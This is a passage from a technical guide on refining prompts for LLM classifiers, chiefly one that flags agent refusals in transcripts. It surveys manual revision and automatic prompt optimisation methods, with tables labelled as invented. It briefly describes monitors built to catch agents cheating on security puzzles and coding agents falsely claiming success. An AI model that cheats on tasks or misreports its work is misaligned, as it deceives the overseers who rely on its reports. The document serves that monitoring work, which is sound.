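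A team can test whether a rule has any effect by reversing it and checking whether the labels flip. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this for an LLM that grades medical answers. Reversing the criterion flipped the grade in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. The grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. A second small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty.

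Changing the layout of the rules sometimes helps. Halterman and Keith rewrote their codebooks with separate fields for each category, much like the refusal entry in the previous section. Mistral-7B's F1, averaged across categories weighted by size, rose from 0.51 to 0.65 on protest reports but only from 0.14 to 0.15 on party manifestos. The other main remedy is to use a better model. Dubois and colleagues recommend the most capable recent one, because such models tend to follow complex instructions better. They also advise validating the classifier again whenever the model changes.

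**The input lacks the information.** If a person who saw only the classifier's input couldn't decide either, no new rule will help. CAISI's reviewers struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had solved its task, so CAISI added the score to the input. On security puzzles, where an agent must find a hidden string, the reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating. They became much more reliable once CAISI supplied the intended solution. CAISI also found unclear rules in the agents' instructions. One rule forbade looking up "any additional information" about a software flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the source code. After CAISI corrected such rules, its reviewers raised fewer false alarms. A refusal classifier might lack the output of the agent's tools, which is needed to tell a command that crashed from one the agent never ran.

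### Typical edits and their side effects

Most edits take one of four forms. The examples in this table are invented:

| Edit | Example for the refusal classifier | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that widens the category | "Declining one step counts as a refusal." | New false positives, such as agents that skipped a step they didn't need |
| An exclusion | "A tool failure is not a refusal." | New false negatives, where an agent both declines a step and reports a broken tool |
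| A contrasting pair of examples | "The agent won't run the exploit: refusal. It runs the exploit, which crashes: no refusal." | The model may match the topic or wording of the examples and overlook the difference between them |
| An order of precedence | "Look for a declined step first. If there is one, flag the transcript whatever else happened." | A mistake on the first question decides the label, and later rules can't correct it |

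Contrasting examples are popular, and CAISI's reviewers did best with concrete examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. But as Mishra and colleagues note, a model may reach the correct label by following patterns in the labelled examples rather than the definition. A good pair of examples therefore differs as little as possible except on the point at issue. If the team takes an example from its development set, it should exclude that transcript from the score, since the prompt now contains its correct label.

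When two rules apply to the same text, it helps to state which takes precedence. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which describes classifiers that detect misleading claims by coding agents, includes such a rule for timing. If an agent falsely reports success and corrects itself three messages later, the false report still counts. A refusal classifier needs a similar rule for agents that first decline a step and later carry it out.

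### Two rounds on the invented classifier

Suppose the hypothetical team's first prompt asked only whether the agent refuses its task, leaving out the codebook's rules about failed attempts and single steps. On the 200 development transcripts, it produced 30 false positives and 15 false negatives.

In many of the false positives, a command crashed and the agent wrote that it was "unable" to continue. The codebook doesn't count failed attempts as refusals, so the gold labels are right and the prompt lacks a rule. In round 1, the team adds "A tool failure is not a refusal." False positives fall from 30 to 12, but false negatives rise from 15 to 17. In the two newly missed transcripts, the agent declined a step and reported a broken tool in the same message.

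In most of the false negatives, the agent declined one step and completed the others. In round 2 the team adds "Declining one step counts as a refusal" to the prompt. False negatives fall from 17 to 7, but false positives rise from 12 to 15 because the model now flags three agents that skipped an unnecessary step.

| Invented results | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
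|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 35 | 15 | 30 | 120 | 54% | 70% | 77.5% |
| After round 1 | 33 | 17 | 12 | 138 | 73% | 66% | 85.5% |
| After round 2 | 43 | 7 | 15 | 135 | 74% | 86% | 89% |

There are still 50 refusals and 150 other transcripts, so the last row follows from the two error counts. With 7 refusals missed, 50 − 7 = 43 are true positives. With 15 false alarms, 150 − 15 = 135 are true negatives. Then

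$$\text{precision} = \frac{43}{43+15} \approx 74\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{43}{50} = 86\%, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{43+135}{200} = 89\%$$

In round 1, accuracy rose by eight points but recall fell by four, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed that its classifier had become slightly worse at finding refusals.

Rerunning only the errors saves time, but it can't reveal any harm from an edit, because with two possible labels, a wrong label that changes must become right. If the team had done this after round 2, it would have found that 10 of its 29 errors had gone and 19 remained, which would have suggested an accuracy of 181/200 (90.5%) and a precision of 43/55 (78%). Both figures are too high because they leave out the three new false positives, which were labeled correctly before the edit. Even an edit that flipped one label in ten at random would correct about 4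 or 5 of the first prompt's 45 errors. A team that reran only those errors would see an improvement and miss the 15 or 16 or so of the 155 correct labels that the edit had spoiled.

Totals can also hide changes. If false positives rise from 12 to 15, the edit may have added three, or it may have added eight and corrected five, which would suggest that its effects are much less predictable. For this reason, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* reports repaired and broken answers separately, along with the net change.

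In the same experiment, researchers tested ten versions of a prompt that differed only in whitespace. The net change in correct answers ranged from −0.4 to +1.7 percentage points for one small model and from −1.7 to +4.2 for another. On 200 transcripts, 4.2 points is about eight labels. The two refusals lost in round 1 could easily be noise, and the 3.5-point gain in accuracy from round 2 is within the same range. The better evidence for round 2 is that the ten recovered refusals are the kind the edit was meant to catch. A team can measure the noise in its own classifier by running a few trivial variants of the prompt before revising it.

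Whether round 2 was worth its side effect depends on what the team needs. It added ten true positives and three false positives, so 77% of the new flags were right. The grammar project, which gives precision more weight than recall, rejects any new rule whose precision is below about 80% on the cases inspected. A team that wants to find nearly every refusal would accept the edit.

### The loop in practice

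Dubois and colleagues followed these steps with the refusal classifier mentioned earlier, which gives each transcript one of four labels. "No refusal" means the agent made an earnest attempt, "partial refusal" means it showed some reluctance but still made meaningful progress, "indirect refusal" means it avoided the task without openly declining, and "critical refusal" means it declined persistently and never tried. The team considered having the classifier stop at the first sign of refusal, but decided against it because agents sometimes refuse and then comply.

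They ran the classifier on 10 transcripts, then on 20. Sometimes the model continued the agent's puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified the context in the prompt. A run this small is enough to find that kind of fault. They then validated the classifier on 400 samples, with gold labels from one researcher. It achieved the F1 of 0.998 mentioned earlier and 99.0% accuracy across the four labels.

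They widened the definition of an indirect refusal only after this validation, to include agents that declare a puzzle unsolvable. They ran the new version on the same validation set and found that it separated the kinds of non-compliance better, but they gave no new score, so the 0.998 applies to the older definition. The new definition is also harder to apply. In UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a refusal scanner is meant to find agents that decline because of their safety rules rather than agents that can't do the task, and an agent that declares a puzzle unsolvable might be doing either.

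CAISI began its search for cheating with "overzealous" reviewers. It told them, for example, to flag any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the intended one. It then refined the rules to remove false positives. This order makes sense for rare behaviour, because people can find false positives by reading the flagged transcripts, while missed cases are hidden among thousands of transcripts that nobody reads. In the finished system, CAISI gave each reviewer a list of known ways to cheat, with examples to include and exclude and an "other" category for anything new. The reviewers cited message numbers so that people could check their claims quickly. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This protects precision, but it can't show how many cases the reviewers missed.

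*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* had the opposite priority, which was to avoid false positives among the most serious cases. The researchers ran a draft prompt on 100 random transcripts, checked the cases it marked "severe" and rewrote the instructions. After several rounds, they had a second model argue that the behaviour was absent from each severe case, and reviewed the disagreements themselves. They also compared the results with a small hand-labelled set.

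*Co-DETECT* (Xiong, Ni et al., 2025) automates the search for gaps in a definition and leaves the decisions to an expert. The expert supplies a draft codebook and 500 to 1,000 texts. An LLM labels every text with a confidence score and, where confidence is low, writes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". The system groups similar cases, usually 10 to 20 at a time, and a second model writes a more general rule for each group. The expert accepts, edits or rejects these rules, and the LLM labels the texts again.

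After one round, F1 on three public datasets changed as follows:

| Task | Original codebook | With added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Positive emotions | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Negative emotions | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The large gain came from a codebook so incomplete that the model almost never found a positive emotion unless the codebook named it. The other gains are small, and all three final scores are still low. Three participants checked 41 texts and found that the suggested descriptions fitted 33. All ten people in the user study were satisfied with the system, but five of them were co-authors, and four of the ten worried that it overlooked edge cases. It probably does, because it looks for them only where the model's reported confidence is low. Xiong and colleagues name this reliance on reported confidence as the system's main limitation. Gold labels would also expose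 confident errors, so this kind of flagging can supplement reading false positives and false negatives but can't replace it.

### When people change their standard

Reading the outputs also changes people's minds about what the gold labels should be, which so far have stayed fixed while the prompt changed. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners use a tool that builds automatic checks from thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. The practitioners graded the outputs of an LLM that picked well-known people and organisations out of tweets.

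Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants, for example, at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of them twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

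Some of this drift is just learning, because people need criteria to grade with but often can't state a criterion until they see a case that requires it. Lowering the standard to match what the model already does is more worrying, because the classifier then scores better without having improved.

The usual answer is to number each version of the definition and relabel whenever it changes. Shankar and colleagues suggest regrading, which they compare to teachers changing a marking scheme partway through a pile of exams. The team would store the version number with every gold label and every result, and compare two prompts only against gold labels from the same version. Software can do part of the bookkeeping. According to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, the transcript-analysis tool Inspect Scout records the classifier's version with its results.

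If a team changes its definition of a label, it has to relabel the whole set, not just the errors. Suppose that after round 2 the invented team decides that leaving a step for a human, with a note explaining why, isn't a refusal after all. Four of the 7 false negatives are transcripts of this kind. If the team relabels only those four, accuracy rises from 89% to 182/200, or 91%, although the classifier's output hasn't changed. But if five of the 43 true positives are also of this kind, they become false positives under the new definition, and accuracy is really 177/200, or 88.5%, slightly lower than before the change.

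Even relabelling every example may not remove the model's influence, because someone who has spent days reading its labels may apply the new definition the way the model does. Dubois and colleagues recommend that annotators not see the classifier's outputs. Inspect Scout lets people enter gold labels from the page that displays the classifier's results, which Meridian Labs calls a natural way to work. This is convenient for collecting errors, but it is a poor way to relabel a set that will be used to measure accuracy. It would be better to have someone who hasn't read the outputs relabel that set using the new definition.

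Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle, since their participants' criteria depended on the particular outputs they were grading. But their case is harder than that of a refusal classifier. Revising the prompt of an LLM that writes text changes its outputs, which may raise new questions. Revising a classifier's prompt leaves the transcripts unchanged, so surprises should become rarer as people read more of them. A numbered definition and independent relabelling should therefore be enough for comparing prompts on a fixed set of transcripts. They aren't enough for tracking refusals over several years, because new agents may refuse in ways the definition doesn't cover. If the team changes the definition in response, it also has to relabel a sample of the old transcripts, or part of any apparent trend may come from the new definition. Relabelling can't settle which definition is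 better, because that depends on what the team wants to measure.

### When to stop

OpenAI's experts stopped when they were satisfied with the policy. It is safer to set a target before the first round, such as a minimum precision and recall, and to check it on the validation set. A team should also stop, or change its approach, in any of these situations:

- Most of the remaining errors are disputed transcripts or lack information that the classifier would need.
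- Each edit adds about as many errors of one kind as it removes of the other.
- The gains are no larger than those from trivial changes such as extra whitespace.
- A proposed rule describes one particular transcript. Dubois and colleagues warn against fitting the instructions to specific cases.
- The development score keeps rising while the validation score has stopped.

If the rules are clear and the model still doesn't follow them, the team can try a model trained to apply written policies, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI tested it by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the gold labels under all of them. By this measure, it did better than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. Developers can also read its reasoning to see how it interpreted a policy, which helps them find the cause of an error. However, in some of OpenAI's launches,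 safety reasoning of this kind used as much as 16% of total computing power.

A team with plenty of labelled examples may still do better to train a classifier, as OpenAI found. In Halterman and Keith's tests, training a small model, Mistral-7B, on about 21,000 labelled reports of violence in Pakistan raised its F1 from 0.53 to 0.82. Training it on 4,710 of the protest reports, which are much longer, raised its F1 only from 0.65 to 0.72.

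## Letting a model revise the prompt

In the manual loop, a person reads the errors, works out their cause and edits the prompt. A language model can do this instead. The team sends it the classifier's current prompt with some texts the classifier mislabelled, and asks for a better prompt. Researchers call this automatic prompt optimisation, and they call the request a meta-prompt. The model that rewrites the prompt can be the classifier itself or a stronger model.

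### The general loop

Most methods are versions of one procedure:

```
Input: first prompt P0, development set D, validation set V, rounds T

candidates = [P0]
score[P0]  = label agreement of P0 on V

repeat T times:
    P     = choose a prompt from candidates
    batch = draw some labelled examples from D
    run P on batch and collect the errors
    notes = ask a model why P led to these errors
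    Q     = ask a model to rewrite P in light of notes
    score[Q] = label agreement of Q on V
    add Q to candidates

return the candidate with the highest score
```

The methods differ mainly in what input the rewriting model receives, how many rewrites it produces, and which earlier prompt each round starts from. The rewriting model receives examples only from the development set, and the validation set provides only scores.

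Because the model reads one batch at a time, it can easily miss one kind of error entirely. The first prompt in the invented example gets 45 of 200 development transcripts wrong, so a random batch of 20 would contain four or five errors. If ten of the 200 are refusals the prompt misses because the agent declined only one step, about a third of such batches would contain none of the ten. The problem would be worse in a random sample with 5% refusals, because a batch of 20 would contain one refusal on average and nearly all the errors would be false positives. A team that automates the loop therefore still needs a development set rich in refusals.

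### Written criticism in place of a gradient

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, borrowed the idea for their method, ProTeGi, from the way engineers train neural networks. In gradient descent, a program computes how the error would change with each parameter, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Users who reach a model through a company's interface can't compute anything like that for the wording of a prompt. ProTeGi uses written criticism instead. One round goes like this:

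1. Run the prompt on 64 labelled examples and take the errors in groups of four.
2. For each group, ask a model for four "reasons why the prompt could have gotten these examples wrong".
3. For each reason, ask for an edited prompt, and then for two paraphrases of the edit.
4. Pick eight of the new prompts at random for each parent, score them, and carry the best four prompts into the next round.

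Carrying several prompts forward at once is known as beam search. It guards against a revision that looks good early and leads nowhere.

Scoring every candidate on every example would be expensive, so ProTeGi spends its tests unevenly. At each step it tests the candidate *p* with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

where *Q*(*p*) is the candidate's average score so far, *N*(*p*) is the number of examples already spent on it, *t* is the step and *c* is a constant. The left-hand term favours prompts that have done well, and the right-hand term favours prompts with few tests behind them. On one task, this rule led to an F1 of 0.85, against 0.77 when every candidate received the same number of tests.

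Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi with GPT-3.5 on four classification tasks: hate speech, false statements, Arabic sarcasm, and "jailbreak" messages, which try to get an AI system to break its rules. ProTeGi raised F1 by an average of 15.3% over prompts that engineers had written in one quick pass, and by 3.9% over a search that only paraphrased the prompt. Scores peaked after about three rounds of revision.

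In one of their own examples, the classifier missed a message with the gold label "jailbreak" that asked for a list of common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreak attacks, and the rewritten prompt asked whether a message was related to child grooming. This would have fixed the error but changed the category from jailbreaks to child grooming. Such a prompt should score poorly in validation and be dropped, but a subtler change of category may survive, so somebody has to check the final prompt against the codebook.

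The comparison with gradients is also loose. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave the rewriting model wrong gold answers, which should have made the prompt worse if criticism worked like a gradient. They found no significant loss of accuracy with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. They think most of the gain came from general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping to the answer format, and little from the content of particular errors. Labelling tasks with project-specific rules that a model can't guess are probably different, because the gold labels provide information that general advice doesn't.

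Melcer and colleagues also looked at why one prompt did so well on the logic puzzles. It told the model, in capital letters, that the puzzles always have definite answers. This was false, because "unknown" was sometimes right, but it raised accuracy because the model answered "unknown" far too often. They call this prevalence hacking. It could easily happen with a refusal classifier, because when refusals are rare, a prompt that almost never flags anything still gets high accuracy. It is safer to have the loop choose prompts by F1, or by precision at a minimum recall, than by accuracy.

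### Searching over many prompts

Later methods put more effort into deciding which prompt to revise next. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) keeps a growing pool of prompts, each revised from an earlier one. In each round, it runs one prompt on a small batch and collects a score and written feedback for each example. A model then uses the feedback to rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt beats its parent on the same batch, GEPA scores it on the validation set and adds it to the pool.

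GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise by comparing prompts' scores on each validation example. It keeps any prompt that has the best score on at least one example, unless another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks at random from the remaining prompts, favouring those that lead or tie on more examples. Suppose prompt A labels 90 of 100 validation transcripts correctly and prompt B labels 85, including 6 that A gets wrong. A search that always revised the highest-scoring prompt would never return to B. GEPA would pick B nearly half the time, so it could build on what B gets right. In a test on four tasks with a small open model, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the highest-scoring prompt and 5.1 for beam search.

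Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. The benchmarks covered tasks such as mathematics, answering questions that need several documents, and following detailed instructions, so they are weak evidence of how much GEPA would improve text classification. GEPA also gets its most detailed feedback in settings such as programming, where a failed attempt produces an error message, whereas a misclassified text provides only the correct label. Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding human explanations where they exist, and a team that kept its annotators' notes on disputed transcripts could use those.

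In *DSPy* (2023), a programmer declares what goes in and what should come out, and a compiler generates the prompt. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPRO, a DSPy optimiser that searches over instructions and demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in the prompt. MIPRO runs the program on training inputs and saves the runs that scored well as possible demonstrations. A language model then drafts several instructions from a summary of the data. Finally, MIPRO uses a statistical model to predict which combinations of instructions and demonstrations will score well, tests some of them on small batches, and updates the predictions.

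With the small model Llama-3-8B, demonstrations usually helped more than better instructions. The exception was a question-answering task with conditional rules, where the form of the answer depended on whether it was a person, a date or a place. The score there rose from 6.0 to 10.4 with demonstrations alone, 14.6 with better instructions alone and 23.3 with both. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had put the rules in the first instruction. On a heart disease task they supplied no criteria for the diagnosis, and accuracy went from 26.8% to 25.8% with an optimised instruction, compared with 79.2% with demonstrations. The optimiser could improve rules it was given but could not discover missing ones. A definition of refusal is a set of conditional rules, so the search should start from the codebook entry rather than from a bare question.

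Agrawal and colleagues think instructions have since become more useful relative to examples, because newer models follow instructions better. GEPA writes only instructions, and it beat MIPRO's successor on all six of their benchmarks with prompts up to 9.2 times shorter. Shorter prompts matter a lot for agent transcripts, where a single worked example can run to many pages. A prompt full of labelled examples is also not strictly zero-shot.

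### Inventing the difficult cases

All these methods assume that a team already has labelled examples of its errors. Intent-based Prompt Calibration, the early system that used the word "calibration" for this process, makes its own. Levi and colleagues divided the work among four roles:

- A generator writes texts that the current prompt is likely to get wrong, in equal numbers for each label. After the first round it also sees earlier prompts, the cases that confused them, and some real texts whose style it should copy.
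- An annotator labels the new texts. This can be a person or another model.
- An analyser reads the accuracy, the confusion matrix and the errors, and summarises the main kinds of failure in under 200 tokens.
- A prompt writer reads the summary and the last few prompts with their scores, and writes a new prompt.

The cycle repeats until the score stops improving or the budget runs out. This is sensible for rare categories. For the refusal classifier, a generator might produce the case where the agent leaves one step for a human, exposing that gap in the codebook early. That is useful even if the team writes the edit itself.

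Levi and colleagues tested the system on film reviews, asking whether a review contains a spoiler and whether it calls for parental guidance. The first spoiler prompt was a single question with a yes-or-no answer. On both tasks the system beat two earlier optimisers and varied less from run to run. They then removed parts of it, using 50 training examples on the spoiler task:

| Version of the system | Accuracy with GPT-4 Turbo | Accuracy with GPT-3.5 |
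|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.4% | 72.6% |
| Without new cases in each round | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| Without synthetic cases | 83.3% | 62.6% |
| Without the analyser | 77.8% | 64.3% |

With the stronger model, the written analysis of errors mattered more than the synthetic cases did.

However, GPT-4 Turbo, rather than a person, produced the gold labels for the reviews. It followed a long, detailed prompt that the researchers wrote to represent a user's preferences, and the system had to recover the content of that hidden prompt from the labels. In half of these runs, GPT-4 Turbo was also the classifier, so a prompt that reproduced nearly all the labels was certain to exist. Human labels can be inconsistent, as in the Pakistan data, in which case no prompt can reproduce them all. The test set was also half positive and half negative, whereas a large majority of real reviews are "no", so the accuracy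 figures don't show how many false alarms the prompt would raise in use.

The meta-prompts also create a risk, because they tell the analyser that the labels are "absolutely correct" and tell the prompt writer to follow the analysis even where it seems to contradict the task. That makes sense if the labels define what the user wants. But if an annotator makes a mistake, the system turns it into a rule, whereas a person revising by hand would reread the transcript and correct the label.

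A later system, *SIPDO*, uses the same pairing of a case generator and a prompt writer for question answering and reasoning.

### Turning errors into rules

The closest automatic counterpart to the manual method is ERGO, short for Error-Guided Optimization. Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Errors to Rules*, designed it for text classification. ERGO starts from one sentence that lists the permitted labels. It shuffles about 200 labelled examples and deals them into batches of 20, so that it reads each example once. It then repeats these steps for each batch:

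1. Classify the batch with the current prompt.
2. Give a model the prompt with all the right and all the wrong answers from the batch.
3. Ask it to diagnose which labels the classifier confuses and why, to prescribe rules that would separate them, and to rewrite the whole prompt, including its examples.
4. Score the new prompt on the full validation set, usually 100 examples.

The next batch starts from the newest prompt even if its score fell, but at the end ERGO returns whichever prompt scored highest on the validation set. The right answers are there because Cui and colleagues found that, without them, the model applies a new rule too broadly and causes errors in cases the prompt already handled. Manual edits have the same side effect.

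The evaluation compared ERGO with other methods on eight datasets, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and averaging results over five runs. The simplest of these other methods puts 20 varied labelled examples in the prompt and does no searching.

| Dataset and number of labels | Starting prompt | 20 varied examples | DSPy | GEPA | ERGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, type of question (6) | 71.9 | 89.3 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
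| CLINC150, user's intent (150) | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| RTE, whether one text implies another (2) | 93.1 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| Ethos, hate speech (2) | 63.4 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 88.1 |
| Yahoo Answers, topic (10) | 72.8 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups, topic (20) | 67.6 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 66.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, film reviews (2) | 91.4 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.8 |
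| MASSIVE, user's intent (60) | 89.4 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 87.8 |
| **Average accuracy (%)** | 80.3 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.6 |

The four methods tie on average. ERGO gained 5.3 points over its starting prompt, but all of that gain came from TREC and Ethos. Its gains and losses on the other six datasets cancelled out, and on three of them it scored below its starting prompt.

ERGO can help when labels follow a hidden convention, as it did on TREC. The dataset's annotators put questions about companies, schools and other organisations under "human beings", which the label's name doesn't suggest. In one run, a batch contained a question about a Japanese electronics company that the classifier had placed under "entities". The model inferred that the dataset treats companies as groups of people and added a rule, which corrected more than 25 test questions. Compared with the 20 varied examples,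 the new prompt raised accuracy on "human beings" from 89.9% to 95.4% but lowered it on questions about abbreviations from 91.1% to 86.7%. Overall, ERGO was only 0.7 points more accurate than the 20 examples.

The score shows only that the rule reproduces the gold labels, not whether a company should count as a human being, which is a question about the codebook. If a loop like this one added "a warning counts as a refusal" to the invented team's prompt, the team should ask whether it meant that or whether its annotators had drifted.

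### Which errors a rule can fix

Cui and colleagues propose three conditions for errors that written rules can fix. They call them discovery, structure and repairability.

Discovery means that the errors reveal a distinction that recurs. The error on the Japanese company did, because many other questions depended on the same convention. Structure means that a few rules can cover many errors. In TREC, a single pair of labels caused most of the confusion. In CLINC150, many rare confusions share one cause, the difference between requesting an action and asking for information. This difference separates a request to set up a reminder from a question about existing reminders, as well as several other pairs of labels. Repairability means that a rule corrects errors without changing many correct labels to wrong ones. On Ethos, the first rule required hate speech both to target people for their identity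 and to dehumanise or threaten them. Accuracy in that run rose from 68% to 86.8%, and two narrower rules then added a little more.

The errors on 20 Newsgroups lack structure because the topics overlap in many different ways. The three most common confusions account for only 16.7% of the errors, compared with 60.7% in TREC. ERGO wrote rules based on keywords, which gave wrong results on neighbouring topics. GEPA's vaguer advice to look beyond the keywords worked better, and the 20 examples worked best.

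To test the conditions, Cui and colleagues tried ERGO on six more datasets. As they had predicted, it did not win on the three where the errors were scattered. But it didn't win on the other three either, so the results don't show that scattered errors were the reason. Concentrated errors were not enough for ERGO to win. In a set of news articles, the three most common confusions made up 69.3% of the errors, but the label names already conveyed those distinctions.

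For a classifier with two labels, counting confused pairs doesn't reveal any pattern in the errors, because every error is either a false positive or a false negative. The invented team has to look for patterns within each group by noting the causes of errors, as in the manual method. Its crashed commands and half-completed tasks meet all three conditions fairly well, but disputed transcripts don't, no matter who writes the rule.

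### Moving a prompt to a cheaper model

A team can use a strong model to revise the prompt and a cheaper one to classify with it. Cui and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write the prompts and the smaller Haiku 4.5 apply them. Haiku's average accuracy rose from 74.1% with the starting prompt to 82.9%, about the same as the 82.4% it reached with prompts it had revised itself. The gain again came from two datasets, with Haiku improving by about 35 points on TREC and 37 on Ethos. Its accuracy on the other six changed by between −2.0 and +2.4 points.

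Some models benefit less than others. When the open model Gemma 3 27B both revised the prompt and classified the texts, accuracy on TREC stayed at about 41%, and the average gain across all eight datasets was 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

Extra rounds of ERGO added little accuracy in tests with Sonnet 4.5, where the average was 85.2% after one round and 85.5% after ten. A team could run one round, read the rules it produced, and decide whether to continue. ERGO took about 16 minutes per dataset, against roughly 30 for DSPy and GEPA. ProTeGi needed nearly eight times as many model calls as ERGO and scored 1.2 points lower in a separate comparison.

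### Finding wrong gold labels

The comparison also turned up likely errors in the test labels. On 162 examples (4.6% of the total), ERGO, DSPy and GEPA all gave the same answer in all five runs, but the gold label was different. Cui and colleagues reviewed these examples by hand and judged most to be clear annotation errors and the rest ambiguous. Leaving them out did not change the gaps between the methods.

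A team can build the same kind of list from its own candidate prompts, at no extra cost, and send it to annotators. All three methods used the same underlying model, so their agreement may reflect that model's biases and not be independent evidence of a wrong label. The list can also include correct labels. Before ERGO found its rule, every TREC question about a company would have looked mislabeled. The precautions for correcting gold labels by hand therefore apply to this list too.

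### Rewriting definitions for an embedding classifier

Rehmat, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Definition Refinement for Zero-Shot Classification via LLM-Based Semantic Prototype Optimization*, applied a similar loop to a different sort of classifier. Theirs sends no prompt to an LLM when it labels a text. An embedding model turns each web page, and each category's definition, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The classifier then assigns the category whose definition lies closest to the page:

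$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j}\ \cos\bigl(f(x), f(d_j)\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the embedding model, *x* is the page, *dⱼ* is the definition of category *j*, and the cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. An LLM is used only between rounds, when it reads the current definitions, their scores and examples from the categories that the classifier confuses most, and rewrites the definitions. In the most elaborate version, it also receives earlier definitions and their scores, and the loop sometimes accepts a slightly worse set to avoid getting stuck.

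The new definitions raised macro-F1 for all 13 embedding models that Rehmat and colleagues tried. On a set of web pages in ten categories, the best model's score rose from 62.7 to 75.5. These figures come from the best combination of rewriting model and settings for each embedding model, so a team that tries just one combination should expect a smaller gain.

The idea of showing the rewriting model the categories that are confused most often also applies to prompts, but the size of the gains probably doesn't, because an embedding classifier only measures how similar two texts are and can't apply a rule. For instance, the revised definition of online retail lists prices, shopping carts, product filters and customer accounts, which brings it closer to shop pages because they tend to mention those things. An exclusion such as "a tool failure is not a refusal" could easily make this kind of classifier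 less accurate, since it would bring the definition of refusal closer to every transcript about tool failures.

### When automatic revision is worth trying

The least favourable results come from *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six optimisation methods on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 49% of these 72 runs, the final prompt scored lower than the unoptimised one. With Amazon Nova Lite, a weaker model, the average score was lower than the unoptimised prompt's for 14 of the 24 combinations of method and task.

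On HelpSteer2, which required ratings against a rubric in JSON, all six methods improved Haiku's average score, and the best raised it from 68.0 to 74.8. Haiku could produce JSON but did so only when the prompt specified it. On the other three tasks, the best methods gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points, which is within the noise. If every HelpSteer2 run beat the original prompt, about 35 of the other 54 runs (65%) scored below it.

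In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the prompts in a two-step system need to be optimised together. Joint optimisation is one of the reasons for using a tool like DSPy. They wrote ten prompts for each step and tried all 100 pairs on three tasks. The best prompt for one step never depended significantly on the prompt for the other. A team whose classifier first extracts suspicious passages and then labels them could probably revise the two prompts separately.

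The failure rate itself shouldn't be applied to classifiers, because the tasks were mostly writing or evaluating free text, such as summaries and feedback, and each method had only 20 training questions. ERGO had about 200 training examples and about 100 more for choosing among prompts. A team that has followed the steps in the earlier sections will have more than 20, though Zhang and colleagues may be right that 20 is what most practitioners have.

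Their explanation also fits the results for label classification. Optimisation helped where a prompt could supply something that the model was able to use but did not use by default. On HelpSteer2 this was an output format, and on TREC it was a convention about companies. Where nothing like this was missing, results moved up or down by a point or two. Zhang and colleagues expect such opportunities to shrink as new models learn the usual prompting tricks. That may well happen with formats and step-by-step reasoning, but not with a team's private decision about what counts as a refusal, because a model can't work that out from general ability alone.

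Zhang and colleagues also found that the results depended on the model. On Nova Lite, only one of the six methods improved performance on HelpSteer2. A team that changes its model should therefore check whether the optimised prompt still beats the plain one.

They offer a test of whether there is room to improve, which takes ten minutes and costs about $5. A model writes 10 to 20 different prompts, and the user scores them on 20 held-out examples and compares the best with the unoptimised prompt. If the best is more than 2 points ahead, optimisation is worth trying. Otherwise they advise keeping the unoptimised prompt and working on something else. The test separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks, but they derived it from those same four tasks.

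It also needs changing for a classifier. On 20 transcripts, each label counts for 5 points, so a gain of 2 points can't occur, and the best of 20 prompts will usually be a label or two ahead by luck. Even on 200 transcripts, 2 points is only four labels, and adding whitespace changed more than that in the experiment described earlier. The invented team could run the test on a validation set of a few hundred transcripts and set the threshold above the variation it measured with trivial changes to the prompt. One of the candidates should be a prompt containing the full codebook entry, since adding it takes almost no work and supplies most of what an optimiser would otherwise have to infer from the errors.

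## Testing whether the revised prompt works on new data

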